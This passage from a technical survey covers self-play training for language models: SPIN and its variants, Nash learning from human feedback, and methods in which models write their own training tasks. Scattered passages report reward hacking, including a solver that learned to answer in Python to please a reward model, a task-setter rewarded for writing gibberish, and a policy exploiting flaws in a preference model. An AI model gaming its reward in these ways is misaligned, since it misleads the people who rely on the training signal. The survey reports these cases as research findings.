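If nothing changes, the loss is 2 log 2, or about 1.39. If both probabilities halve, it rises to log 3 + log 1.5, or about 1.50, so the loss now penalizes reducing the probability of the dataset's answers. The best model still matches the data, and the researchers prove that exact training would keep that model once it reached it.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, from largely the same team, kept the comparison between answers but added a fixed point. Their method, T-SPIN, also uses an answer y₀ that the initial model wrote before the first round. With their default settings, the loss from the second round onwards is

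ℓ( log π(y) − log π(y′) ) + 0.1 ℓ( log π(y′) − log π(y₀) ), where ℓ(g) = log( 1 + exp(−g) ).

The added term favours the latest model's answers over the initial model's. This comparison still provides a training signal even if the latest answers become indistinguishable from the dataset's. It pushes the model away from where it started, whereas α-SPIN pulls it back.

T-SPIN also drops the division by p. In SPIN, this division can give a dataset answer a higher score than the model's answer even when the dataset answer is less probable. The researchers found this in nearly half of the pairs they examined. Without the division, the answer with the higher score is always the more probable one.

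However, the division also makes SPIN stop changing the model once it matches the data. Suppose the current model in the example gives A 60% of the time, exactly as the data does. The first term of T-SPIN's loss alone is lowest for a model that gives A 50% of the time. If the initial model gave A 20% of the time, both terms together are lowest at about 54%. Minimizing this loss exactly would therefore move a model that already matches the data away from it, so something else must explain T-SPIN's stability in experiments.

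Both papers compare SPIN with their own method over five rounds, using 50,000 examples from UltraChat200k. The SPACE results start from the original Mistral-7B, and the T-SPIN results start from the fine-tuned version that Chen and colleagues used. Each average covers ten benchmarks, but the two papers use different sets, so the averages are comparable only within each paper.

| Round | SPIN | SPACE | SPIN | T-SPIN |
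|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 48.42 | 48.42 | 38.56 | 38.56 |
| 1 | 48.51 | 50.18 | 40.07 | 39.75 |
| 2 | 47.82 | 51.48 | 39.84 | 42.56 |
| 3 | 49.33 | 51.83 | 41.14 | 42.79 |
| 4 | 48.61 | 52.03 | 40.92 | 43.23 |
| 5 | 48.57 | 52.43 | 40.62 | 43.47 |

Both times, SPIN peaked in the third round and then fell by less than a point. The other two methods rose in every round. T-SPIN also beat supervised fine-tuning, which reached 42.01 with four times as much data.

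Two benchmarks, GSM8K and IFEval, account for about half of SPACE's total improvement and nearly nine-tenths of T-SPIN's. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. T-SPIN's score on it rose from 2.76 to 31.08. Such a low starting score suggests that much of the improvement was in following the required form, which a model can learn from examples without becoming more capable in general.

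When the researchers removed the comparison with the initial model, T-SPIN finished at 41.79, still above SPIN. Dropping the division by p therefore accounts for roughly 1.2 points of T-SPIN's final lead, and that comparison for 1.7.

### SPIN as adversarial imitation

SPIN's game resembles an older technique called *adversarial imitation*. One player looks for a reward that expert behaviour earns and the policy's behaviour does not, and the policy trains to earn that reward. The game ends when no such reward exists. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* that SPIN fits this description, with the language model playing both parts.

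Their result for SPIN's usual loss starts from the formula for an exact round. Substituting it into the KL divergence from the data to the new model gives

KL(d ‖ π) = (1 − 1/λ) KL(d ‖ p) + log Z,

where Z is the sum that normalises the new model's probabilities. If λ is at least 1, Z is never greater than 1, so log Z is never positive. Each round therefore multiplies the divergence by at most 1 − 1/λ. In the example at λ = 2, the first round cuts it from 0.38 to 0.10, more than the guaranteed half.

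This is the forward KL, the same quantity that supervised fine-tuning minimises. With unlimited data and perfect training, SPIN and plain imitation would produce the same model, so SPIN's advantage can only come from how it learns when those conditions don't hold.

The proof does not fully match how SPIN is used in practice. It requires λ of at least 1, while Chen and colleagues mostly used 0.1. It also assumes that a language model can represent the data's distribution exactly. A separate theorem covers the general game with a linear loss and bounded rewards, but it applies to the average over all rounds, while people use the model from the last round.

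Li and colleagues also propose their own method, SPIF, which gives each answer a fixed target. Training pulls the scaled log-ratio towards 0.5 for the dataset's answers and −0.5 for the model's, so the objective does not push the log-ratio to grow without limit. They ran three rounds of each method on 50,000 UltraChat examples, with five random seeds. The table averages each method's scores on four benchmarks.

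| Training | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 63.2 | 72.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.9 | 64.3 | 73.3 |
| SPIN | 64.8 | 64.5 | 73.4 |
| SPACE | 65.7 | 64.8 | 73.6 |
| SPIF | 66.7 | 65.5 | 74.0 |

SPIN finished within 0.2 points of supervised fine-tuning on all three models, as expected if both approach the same target. Its five-point gain in the original experiment therefore does not seem typical. That experiment began with a weaker model and included GSM8K, where the starting score was only 27. Qwen3-4B started at 85 on that test, and SPIN raised that score to 86.

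When the researchers ran SPIF for six rounds on Qwen3-4B, the average score levelled off after the third round, which they take as support for a ceiling. Scores can level off for other reasons, such as the dataset not helping with some benchmarks, so the proof is stronger evidence for the ceiling than the experiment is.

### Whether SPIN is self-play

SPIN follows the same procedure as self-play. The model's opponent is a past copy of itself, whose responses become harder to distinguish from the human demonstrations as the model improves. Training on newly generated responses works better than reusing old ones, and including older opponents makes training more stable, as it does in games.

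SPIN differs from self-play in chess in its source of new knowledge. The rules of chess decide who wins, so a program can discover a move that no person has played and learn that it is good. In SPIN, the dataset's answer wins by definition, so even a better answer from the model counts as a loss, and training ends when the model closely imitates the dataset. In that sense, SPIN is imitation learning that uses the model's own answers as negative examples.

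This also limits what we can learn from α-SPIN about balancing imitation against self-play. In Diplomacy, weakening the penalty let the search optimize for points and drift away from human play, whereas weakening α-SPIN's pull towards the base model only moves the trained model closer to the demonstrations. Both ends of α-SPIN's range are forms of imitation, so the small effect of the penalty in the α-SPIN experiments doesn't show how strong the penalty should be when a model trains for reward.

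To get past the ceiling, something other than the dataset must determine the winner. Chen and colleagues suggest a target that changes during training, and other methods ask people or models which of two answers is better. *FormulaSPIN* runs the formulas, so it can distinguish a wrong answer from a correct one in a different style. Adding a separate critic is not enough by itself. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), a critic learns to tell expert answers from the model's, and both reason before they respond, but the model is still trained to produce answers that pass for the expert's.

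*Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines the two kinds of signal. A program first checks whether an answer is correct, and only correct answers receive a score for resembling human ones. The critic that gives this score also trains only on correct answers, so it has to learn how people write instead of detecting errors. As in fictitious play, its training data includes older answers from the model, to keep the model and critic from cycling. Human data still influences how the solutions read, but it no longer limits which problems the model can solve.

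## Nash learning from human feedback: playing against a mixture with the reference model

In SPIN, the dataset's answer wins every comparison. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. A language model then trains to win these comparisons against a mixture of its own current policy and the reference model.

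### Preferences that run in circles

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually gives each answer a score r and assumes that people prefer answer a to answer b with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))). This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which works like Elo ratings in chess. It implies that if people usually prefer a to b and b to c, then they usually prefer a to c.

A group can break this rule even if every member is consistent. Suppose 40% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, 30% rank them B, C, A, and 30% rank them C, A, B. Then 70% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. No set of scores fits these preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Voting theorists call this Condorcet's paradox.

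If developers fit scores anyway, the scores depend on which answers are in the data. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting scores reproduce each answer's average win rate against the answers in the data. If A, B and C are equally common, A gets the highest score. B gets the highest score if 80% of the answers are C and 10% each are A and B, because B beats C. Training on either set of scores without a penalty would produce a model that always gives the highest-scoring answer, even though most people prefer one of the other answers to it.

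Scores and preferences can also disagree when the preferences are not circular. Suppose a weak, a middling and an excellent answer have scores of 0, 0.69 and 2.20. One policy gives the weak answer two-thirds of the time and the excellent one otherwise, for an average of 0.73. Another always gives the middling answer, for an average of 0.69, but wins 50.5% of comparisons with the first. This happens because the average score depends on how much better an answer is, while the win rate depends only on how often people prefer it. Always giving the excellent answer is best on both measures, so the disagreement can matter only when something, such as a penalty, keeps the policy from doing so.

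### The preference game

Let P(a ≻ b) be the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers a to b. In the *preference game*, two players each choose a policy, and each player's score is the probability that a person prefers their policy's answer to the other's. The scores always add up to 1, so one player's gain is the other's loss. An equilibrium policy therefore wins at least half the time against any opponent.

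In the example, the equilibrium is to give A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%. Against this mixture, each of the three answers wins exactly half the time. Munos and colleagues argue that such a policy reflects the diversity of human preferences better than a single answer does. It also changes gradually as the population changes, while the answer with the highest score can switch abruptly. But the policy does not match answers to people, so those who like A least still get it 40% of the time.

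With a KL penalty, the first player's payoff becomes

P(π ≻ π′) − λ KL(π ‖ ρ) + λ KL(π′ ‖ ρ),

where π′ is the opponent's policy. One reason for the penalty is that a preference model is usually most accurate on answers like those the reference model writes. The penalised game has exactly one equilibrium, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies as a quantal response equilibrium. It satisfies

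π(a) ∝ ρ(a) exp( P(a ≻ π)/λ ),

the solution from the first section with the win rate against the policy itself as the reward. Suppose the reference gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6:

| λ | Equilibrium (A, B, C) | Highest win rate against it |
|---|---|---|
| very large | (0.20, 0.20, 0.60) | 58% |
| 0.1 | (0.25, 0.31, 0.44) | 54% |
| 0.01 | (0.39, 0.22, 0.39) | 51% |
| near zero | (0.40, 0.20, 0.40) | 50% |

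### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues' algorithm is called *Nash-MD*, after mirror descent, a family of methods whose steps trade improvement against distance from a starting point. With a learning rate η, each round works as follows:

1. Form the geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference, m(a) ∝ π(a)^(1−ηλ) ρ(a)^(ηλ).
2. Work out how often each answer would beat an answer drawn from m.
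3. Set the new policy proportional to m(a) exp( η P(a ≻ m) ).
4. Return to step 1.

Suppose the current policy is (0.10, 0.80, 0.10), λ is 0.1 and η is 2. The reference then gets 20% of the weight in the mixture, which is about (0.13, 0.70, 0.17). Against this mixture, A wins 62% of the time, B 51% and C 37%, so the new policy is about (0.17, 0.70, 0.13). Mixing moved the policy towards the reference, and step 3 then raised the probability of A because A beats the overused B.

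Ordinary self-play with a penalty uses almost the same update and also starts from m, but it measures win rates against the current policy, while Nash-MD measures them against m.

### Why the last iterate converges

Self-play without a penalty tends to cycle from B to A to C and back to B, as in rock-paper-scissors. Smaller steps slow the cycling but do not stop it. The average of all the policies approaches the equilibrium, but using that average would require storing every past version of the language model.

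Mixing with the reference adds a pull that counteracts the circling. If π* is the equilibrium of the penalised game, Munos and colleagues prove that each round satisfies

KL(π* ‖ new π) ≤ (1 − ηλ) KL(π* ‖ old π) + 2η².

The factor 1 − ηλ comes from mixing with the reference model. Favouring answers that beat m does not increase the distance to π*, because π* does at least as well as m when playing against m, penalties included. The term 2η² is the error from taking a step of finite size.

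With a fixed η, the bound on the divergence stops improving at about 2η/λ. If η shrinks as 2/(λ(t+2)), where t counts the rounds from zero, the divergence after T rounds is at most 8/(λ²(T+1)). The latest policy then converges, so the earlier ones can be discarded.

The proof assumes that the policy is a table of probabilities and that win rates are known exactly. The bound is also loose. At λ = 0.008, the value in Munos and colleagues' main experiment, 10,000 exact rounds would guarantee only that the divergence is below about 12.5.

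### Sampling from a geometric mixture

Playing against m requires sampling answers from it. A program can sample from a plain average of two models by picking one at random and using it to generate the whole answer. This method doesn't work for a geometric mixture such as m, and normalising the mixture exactly would require a sum over every possible answer.

Munos and colleagues instead mix the two models' probabilities for each token (a word or part of a word), which gives a different distribution. Suppose both models begin half their answers with "Yes" and half with "No". After "Yes", both always give the same continuation. After "No", there are two possible continuations, and the current model picks the first 90% of the time, while the reference model picks it 10% of the time.

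With equal weights, the "Yes" answer has a weight of √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, and each of the two "No" answers has a weight of √(0.45 × 0.05) = 0.15. The exact mixture begins with "Yes" 62.5% of the time (0.5/0.8). The token-by-token version does so only 50% of the time, because both models give "Yes" a probability of 50% at the first token. The difference arises because the exact mixture gives less probability to openings after which the models disagree, while the approximation ignores later tokens. Munos and colleagues left the size of this error for future work.

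The practical algorithm also differs from the proved one in other ways. For each prompt, the current model writes one answer and the approximate mixture writes another. A preference model compares them, and a single gradient step adjusts the current model, with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference. The reference's share of the mixture, the *mixing weight*, stays fixed during training, whereas in the proof it shrinks towards zero.

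A fixed mixing weight w also changes the policy that exact training would converge to. That policy would be the penalised best response to the mixture, and the mixture would be the solution at the larger penalty strength λ/(1 − w), by the mixing identity from the translation games section. Diplodocus used a similar arrangement in Diplomacy, where the agent assumed that other players stayed closer to human play than it did.

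### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They fitted a three-billion-parameter preference model to 92,820 human comparisons. It agreed with human ratings on about 78% of test pairs, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size. All the policies started from the same supervised fine-tuned model, which was also the reference model, and trained for 10,000 steps.

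PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, then judged the summaries. The table shows how often it preferred each policy to four others, with a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points.

| Mixing weight | Against reference | Against self-play | Against RLHF | Against best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3% | – | 48.9% | 78.9% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.2% | 59.8% | 83.7% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 50.4% | 51.9% | 80.4% |
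| 0.375 | 98.7% | 54.5% | 56.1% | 81.3% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 49.9% | 50.1% | 83.9% |
| 0.625 | 98.2% | 45.1% | 43.6% | 79.0% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 31.0% | 28.4% | 65.8% |
| 1 (best response to reference) | 94.3% | 21.1% | 14.8% | – |

The policy with a mixing weight of 0.125 beat every other policy. Still, the evidence against large weights is much clearer than the evidence for small ones. The policy with a weight of 0.25 was no better than self-play, although the policies with the next lower and next higher weights were better. Differences between training runs could explain this uneven pattern. The 0.125 policy also beat self-play by only 54.7% to 45.3%, as judged by the training preference model with the KL penalties included.

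The best-response policy did worst, even against the reference model it was trained to beat. Munos and colleagues suggest that it exploited flaws in the preference model. The reference may also have been too weak an opponent. Once nearly every answer beats it, wins give little information about which answers are best.

Munos and colleagues also tried an opponent whose weights were a moving average of the policy's own weights. All four versions lost to self-play, though one lost by a margin within the error. Averaging weights may be a poor substitute for mixing probabilities here. They did not fully tune each method, and they warn against reading the results as proof that their approach beats RLHF, which relied on a different learned model.

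### Keeping the mixture but not sampling from it

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, found a way to use the geometric mixture without drawing answers from it. The current policy writes both answers in each pair, and a preference model picks the winner. If a is the winner and b the loser, training minimises the squared difference between the two sides of

log( π(a)/π(b) ) = log( m(a)/m(b) ) + η/2.

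The mixture appears only as a ratio, so its normalising constant cancels. The program needs only the probabilities that the current and reference models assign to complete answers, which are easy to compute. The target η/2 is the same however strongly people prefer a to b. Preference strength still affects training, because an answer that wins more often has its probability raised more often. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the best solution is exactly the update for penalised self-play.

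They also prove that the last iterate of this update converges, so convergence doesn't require playing against the mixture. But unlike the bound for Nash-MD, their guarantee requires the policy's probabilities to stay within a fixed factor of the reference model's.

In the experiments, a model based on Llama 3 (eight billion parameters) trained for three rounds. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and a knockout tournament picked the best and worst as the training pair. The scores are win rates on two benchmarks, judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

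| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.0% | 10.2% |
| Repeated DPO | 28.5% | 29.6% |
| SPPO (self-play, no reference penalty) | 32.8% | 29.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues' method, no reference penalty | 41.6% | 36.5% |
| The same with the penalty | 42.6% | 37.8% |

The penalty added only about one point on each benchmark, much less than the gap between this method and SPPO. Circular preferences cannot explain that gap either, because the method still scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval when an ordinary reward model, whose preferences cannot be circular, picked the winners. SPPO also raised the starting model's average across six tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions from 55.5 to 59.5, so three rounds without a reference penalty caused no general loss of ability that a penalty could have prevented.

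### Preferences between whole conversations

Asking a user for more details can look worse than answering at once but lead to a better conversation, so Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, compare complete conversations and add up the KL penalty over the turns. They prove that penalised self-play converges in the last iterate in this multi-turn setting too, with a bound that gets worse as the reference model's rarest actions get rarer.

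In Shani and colleagues' main test, one model played a teacher and another played a student with a preferred way of learning. Gemini Ultra, another Google model, supplied the preferences for training. A version that played against a geometric mixture, as in Nash-MD, beat plain self-play 56.1% of the time, averaged over three training runs of each. Shani and colleagues suggest that self-play can become nearly deterministic, which makes the two conversations in a pair too similar to learn much from. The mixture is more random, so its pairs are more varied. More varied pairs could also have helped Nash-MD in the summarisation experiment.

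Both versions beat RLHF trained on whole conversations, but when the preferences concerned single turns, Nash-MD won only 37% of comparisons with RLHF. Shani and colleagues think the single-turn preference model was inaccurate and that training on it moved Nash-MD further from the reference model.

### A second reference that moves

The proofs so far concern policies stored as tables. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) study policies with adjustable parameters, as in neural networks. They prove that penalised self-play converges if λ is large enough relative to how sharply the policy responds to its parameters. With a smaller λ, self-play may become unstable because the best response keeps changing with the policy. They do not know whether the condition is necessary, but in small experiments with weak penalties, self-play did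 not improve steadily.

Their remedy is to penalise the policy for moving away from both the reference and a recent version of itself. By the identity for two references, this is equivalent to a single, stronger penalty for moving away from a geometric mixture of the two. If the reference penalty has strength λ and the other has strength 10λ, the combined penalty has strength 11λ and the reference has one-eleventh of the weight in the mixture.

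The stronger penalty does not change the final equilibrium, because the recent version keeps catching up with the policy, and the second penalty is zero once they match. The proof with two references needs no minimum λ, but it still assumes that the policy's parameters are well behaved, which nobody has shown for large language models.

The practical version, *Nash Prox*, uses a moving average of the model's weights as the second reference. Tiapkin and colleagues tested it on the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3, with a larger Gemma model as the judge. Nash Prox beat self-play with one reference 56.3% of the time. It beat online DPO, which trains on newly generated answers and assumes that scores can represent preferences, 53.4% of the time. Online DPO also beat self-play with one reference, so in this experiment adding the moving reference mattered more than replacing scores with a preference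 game.

They left Nash-MD out of the comparison because sampling from the mixture was too slow. They estimated that each configuration would take around 1,000 GPU hours with the existing software.

### Penalties other than reverse KL

Nash-MD's geometric mixture only works with a reverse KL penalty. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *RSPO*, instead add the penalty directly to SPPO's loss, so they can use any divergence. The table shows their AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates, adjusted for length, with tuned penalties:

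| Base model | SPPO | With a reference penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.5% | 35.4% |
| LLaMA-8B | 38.8% | 43.7% |
| Gemma-2B | 50.5% | 51.8% |

On Mistral and LLaMA, a stronger forward KL penalty shortened answers, while reverse KL raised the win rate measured without adjusting for length. Combining the two worked best on Mistral.

These gains are mostly larger than the one or two points that Zhang and colleagues got from the penalty. The difference may be due to the preference model, which had only 0.4 billion parameters in Tang and colleagues' experiment but eight billion in Zhang and colleagues'. A weaker preference model probably makes more mistakes on unfamiliar answers, so staying near the reference should help more. But the two experiments also used different training methods and starting models.

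Tang and colleagues prove convergence for penalties that curve at least as sharply as reverse KL. Forward KL does not meet this condition everywhere, because it curves less sharply where the policy gives an answer more probability than the reference does. The experiments are therefore better evidence for combining the two penalties than the proof is.

### Convergence results from 2025 and 2026

A penalty makes convergence easier but moves the equilibrium, as the table for A, B and C showed. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove that an older algorithm can reach the original equilibrium without a penalty. Each round, it uses the latest win rates to forecast the next ones and adjusts the policy in advance, which damps the circling. After an initial period, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks exponentially.

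The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every answer some probability. The A, B and C example meets this condition, but it would not if we added a fourth answer that loses to all the others. Language models can write endless bad answers, so the condition is unrealistic for them unless something first removes those answers.

*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows that a penalty also helps when a program has to learn the preferences from comparisons. With a penalty, the policy's shortfall is at most proportional to the square of the error in the estimated preferences, so halving the error cuts this bound to a quarter, rather than to half as it would without a penalty. This holds for a broad class of penalties, not just KL, but the bound grows as the penalty weakens. The result also assumes that preferences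 follow a particular formula based on known features of each answer.

A related problem is choosing which comparisons to collect. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) trains against opponents chosen to reveal poorly learned preferences, and adds a loss term similar to supervised fine-tuning.

Koriyama and Liang (2026) show in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* that a suitable version of mirror descent converges faster the closer preferences are to fitting a single score, though choosing the right step size requires a measure that is hard to compute for large sets of answers. The first round from the reference amounts to RLHF, with each answer's average result against the reference as its score. In the example, that round favours B because B beats C, the reference's usual answer. A's win over B begins to count only in the second round. Koriyama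 and Liang show that two rounds capture most of the correction when preferences are nearly free of circles.

They also question the aim of the game, because an equilibrium policy is chosen to do well against the worst possible opponent, which a deployed language model doesn't face. They propose starting from an answer and repeatedly replacing it with one that people tend to prefer, drawing the candidates from the reference model. To a first approximation, this gives the same result as the preference game when cycles in people's preferences are weak.

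### Who supplied the preferences

People took little direct part in these experiments:

| Experiment | Source of training preferences | Judge of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Munos and colleagues | model fitted to human comparisons | PaLM 2 Large |
| Zhang and colleagues | preference model or reward model | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Shani and colleagues | model fitted to Gemini Ultra's choices | Flan-T5 XL and Gemini Ultra |
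| Tang and colleagues | small preference model | mainly benchmarks judged by models |
| Tiapkin and colleagues | two-billion-parameter Gemma judge | 27-billion-parameter Gemma |

A policy can therefore win by appealing to preferences that the two models share but people do not. Even an exact equilibrium would be defined by the preference model's choices, so it would reflect human preferences only as well as that model does.

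None of these language model experiments shows that circular preferences caused the improvements. Any cycles among the summarisation policies in the PaLM 2 results are within the margin of error, so a single ranking describes the policies well. Preferences between individual answers may still be circular, and a panel of people with differing tastes might produce more cycles than one model acting as judge.

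## Language models that write their own training tasks

SPIN and the preference game start from prompts that people collected. In another kind of self-play, the model writes the prompts too. In one role, the *task-setter*, it writes a question, and in another, the *solver*, it answers the question. The task-setter gets a higher reward for questions that are difficult for the solver, so the questions get harder as the solver improves, much as a chess program that plays itself always faces an opponent of its own strength.

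A language model that writes its own training tasks can write nonsense, repeat itself or ask questions whose answers nobody has checked, whereas the rules of chess guarantee that every game has a valid result. Methods that train on such tasks differ mainly in which human input they keep to prevent these problems.

### A word game that starts from GPT-4's play

In the game Adversarial Taboo, two players hold a conversation, and only the attacker knows the target word. The attacker wins if the defender says the word without realising it is the target. The defender wins by announcing a correct guess. *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) had a language model play both sides, with target words from a list of the 50,000 most common English words. A program can find the winner by searching the conversation for the target, so no model has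 to judge it.

The open models could not reliably follow the rules, so they first learned to imitate GPT-4's games, with a KL penalty of strength 0.1 for moving away from the initial model. In each of the three rounds of self-play that followed, the model played against a copy of itself and trained on the winners' moves, with a penalty of 0.2 for moving away from that copy. As in SPIN, the copy was updated every round. To preserve general language ability, training also included an imitation loss on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers from GPT-3. The imitation data therefore came mostly from other AI systems.

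The table shows the geometric mean of scores on eight benchmarks, most of them tests of reasoning.

| Training | LLaMA-2-7B | Baichuan-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 54.2 |
| Imitating GPT-4's games | 50.2 | 55.5 |
| The same, then imitating Alpaca | 51.2 | 55.8 |
| Imitating GPT-4's games, then one round of self-play | 51.7 | 56.1 |
| The same, then two more rounds | 52.6 | 56.8 |

The third row is the fairest comparison because self-play used the Alpaca data too. Compared with that row, three rounds of self-play added about one point. Baichuan's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 59.0 to 57.8 over the whole process. Cheng and colleagues did not study whether the models had also learned to bluff or cheat.

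### Language Self-Play: no task data, but a fixed reference

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) removed the word list and the example games. One model both sets and solves the tasks, and a special prompt switches it to setting them. It writes several instructions and several answers to each, and a separate reward model scores the answers. The solver's reward for an answer is its score, and the task-setter's reward for an instruction is the negative of the average score of its answers.

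This is a zero-sum game, and the easiest way for the task-setter to win is to write something nobody could answer well. Both roles therefore incur a KL penalty for moving away from the initial model. Suppose the initial model writes gibberish once in a million instructions, and gibberish lowers the solver's score by 1. If the solver is held fixed, the optimal task-setter under the penalty writes gibberish about 2% of the time at a penalty strength of 0.1, but 99.8% of the time at 0.05. Kuba and colleagues call the penalty pivotal, but they report no comparison without it.

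The penalty did not stop every kind of exploitation. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when code was clearly unhelpful. To counter this, the researchers had the initial model grade each exchange for clarity and usefulness on a seven-point scale, and added the grade to both players' rewards.

They tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using GPT-4o to compare the trained model's answers with the initial model's. Ties count separately, so a model compared with a copy of itself would win about a third of the time. Self-play won 40.1% of comparisons without the added grade and 40.6% with it, while ordinary reward training on Alpaca's prompts won 40.9%. When self-play continued from the Alpaca-trained model, the win rate rose to 43.1% with the grade and fell to 40.0% without it. Self-play made the model worse on one group of ordinary chatbot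 requests, probably because the task-setter tended to write tidy, structured instructions.

"Data-free" here means that self-play adds no new prompts. The initial model had already learned to follow instructions, and the reward model's judgements came from outside the game.

### Other substitutes for human questions

Three related methods replace the reward model with some way of establishing a correct answer.

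In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model write short Python programs and then predict their outputs, find inputs that produce a given output, or reconstruct a program from examples. Running the code shows whether an answer is right. The only example they supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged. The training raised a seven-billion-parameter coding model's average score on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-selected problems scored 48.6.

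R-Zero covers questions that no program can check. The solver answers each one several times, and its most common answer becomes the answer key. This requires no human questions or answers, but it can reward the solver for repeating a mistake it makes often. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *SPICE* that R-Zero's performance declines after three or four rounds, as the accuracy of its answer keys drops from 79% to 63%.

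In SPICE, the task-setter reads one of 20,000 documents and writes a question whose answer is in the text, and the solver has to answer it without seeing the document. A four-billion-parameter model averaged 44.9 on eleven tests after this training, compared with 39.5 for R-Zero and 35.8 before training. In a separate comparison, removing the documents lowered the final score from 43.9 to 40.7. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses a search environment in a similar way.

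| Method | What the task-setter starts from | What decides the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | one trivial program | running the code |
| R-Zero | nothing | the solver's most common answer |
| SPICE | raw documents | the document |
| R-Few | up to five human questions at a time | the solver's most common answer, or a human answer |

All four methods also start from a model pretrained on human text.

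### How R-Few uses a few human examples

Yu, Liang and colleagues built R-Few to prevent two failures they saw in R-Zero (*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, 2025): drift, in which the model reinforces its own mistaken beliefs, and loss of diversity, in which the task-setter keeps returning to familiar kinds of question.

The human data is a random 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. That is about 2,300 or 11,600 questions. The task-setter and the solver start as two copies of the same model, and training repeats these steps:

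1. Pick between zero and five human questions at random and put them in the task-setter's prompt.
2. Have the task-setter write a new question.
3. Have the solver answer it eight times, and take the most common answer as the key.
4. Reward the task-setter by 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the solver's success rate, minus a penalty for repeating questions.
5. Pool the new questions with the human ones, and keep those of medium difficulty, with success rates between about 0.3 and 0.7.
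6. Train the solver on this mixture, giving extra weight to the human questions.

If four of the solver's eight answers match the key, the task-setter earns the full reward of 1. Six matches earn 0.5 and eight earn nothing. When the prompt contains no human questions, the task-setter works as in R-Zero, so it can still write questions on subjects that the human examples do not cover.

A KL penalty applies to both roles, but its weight is only 0.01. Most of the human influence comes through the task-setter's prompt and the solver's training data. Yu and colleagues also describe a bonus for questions that resemble the human examples, but neither their reward formula nor their algorithm includes it.

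The human data influences the questions more than the answers. Synthetic questions still get their answer keys from the solver's vote, and step 5 keeps the questions on which the vote was close. Those questions are useful for learning if the key is right, but the most common answer is also most likely to be wrong when the vote is close.

### Whether the examples prevent drift

The wording of R-Zero's questions became less varied in the first 50 training steps, with a measure of variety falling from 35 to below 20. The measure later recovered, but only because the questions became extremely long, and longer texts contain more distinct word pairs. R-Few's questions remained stable in length and variety. Both methods' questions became harder for a fixed model to answer, but Yu and colleagues attribute much of the increase in difficulty in R-Zero to length.

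Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, measured the effect of human examples without training any models. They had models write 1,000 questions under each of several conditions and estimated how many distinct kinds of question each set contained. Without examples, the most varied model produced an estimated 12.0 kinds. The 175 human examples contained 20.0, and a method that drew on all of them produced 29.1. A small human sample can therefore broaden what a model asks as well as pull it towards human questions. Methods that built on one or a few examples at a time, as R-Few does, stayed closer to the variety of the human examples.

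### R-Few's scores

The table shows averages over five mathematics tests and four tests of general reasoning. General-Reasoner is a model trained on all of WebInstruct.

| Training | Human questions | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | none | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | none | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| SPICE | none, but 20,000 documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few, 1% | 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
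| R-Few, 5% | 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With 5% of the data, R-Few beat R-Zero by 2.5 points on the smaller model and 3.0 on the larger one. On the larger model, R-Few also used a twentieth as many human questions as General-Reasoner and scored slightly higher. That lead comes entirely from one test, a set of American mathematics competition problems, on which R-Few scored 72.3 and General-Reasoner 64.8. On the other eight tests, R-Few averaged 54.8 and General-Reasoner 54.9. Matching General-Reasoner with so little data is still impressive, but on the smaller model R-Few was 3.6 points behind.

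SPICE did better than R-Few on the smaller model without using any human questions. Yu and colleagues took the SPICE and Absolute Zero scores from Liu and colleagues' paper, so small differences between those scores and the others may reflect how the models were tested.

They also removed parts of the method, using the larger model and 5% of the data:

| Version | Mathematics | General reasoning |
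|---|---|---|
| Full R-Few | 71.0 | 38.9 |
| Task-setter not trained | 68.0 | 37.4 |
| No initial practice in the question format | 69.1 | 37.9 |
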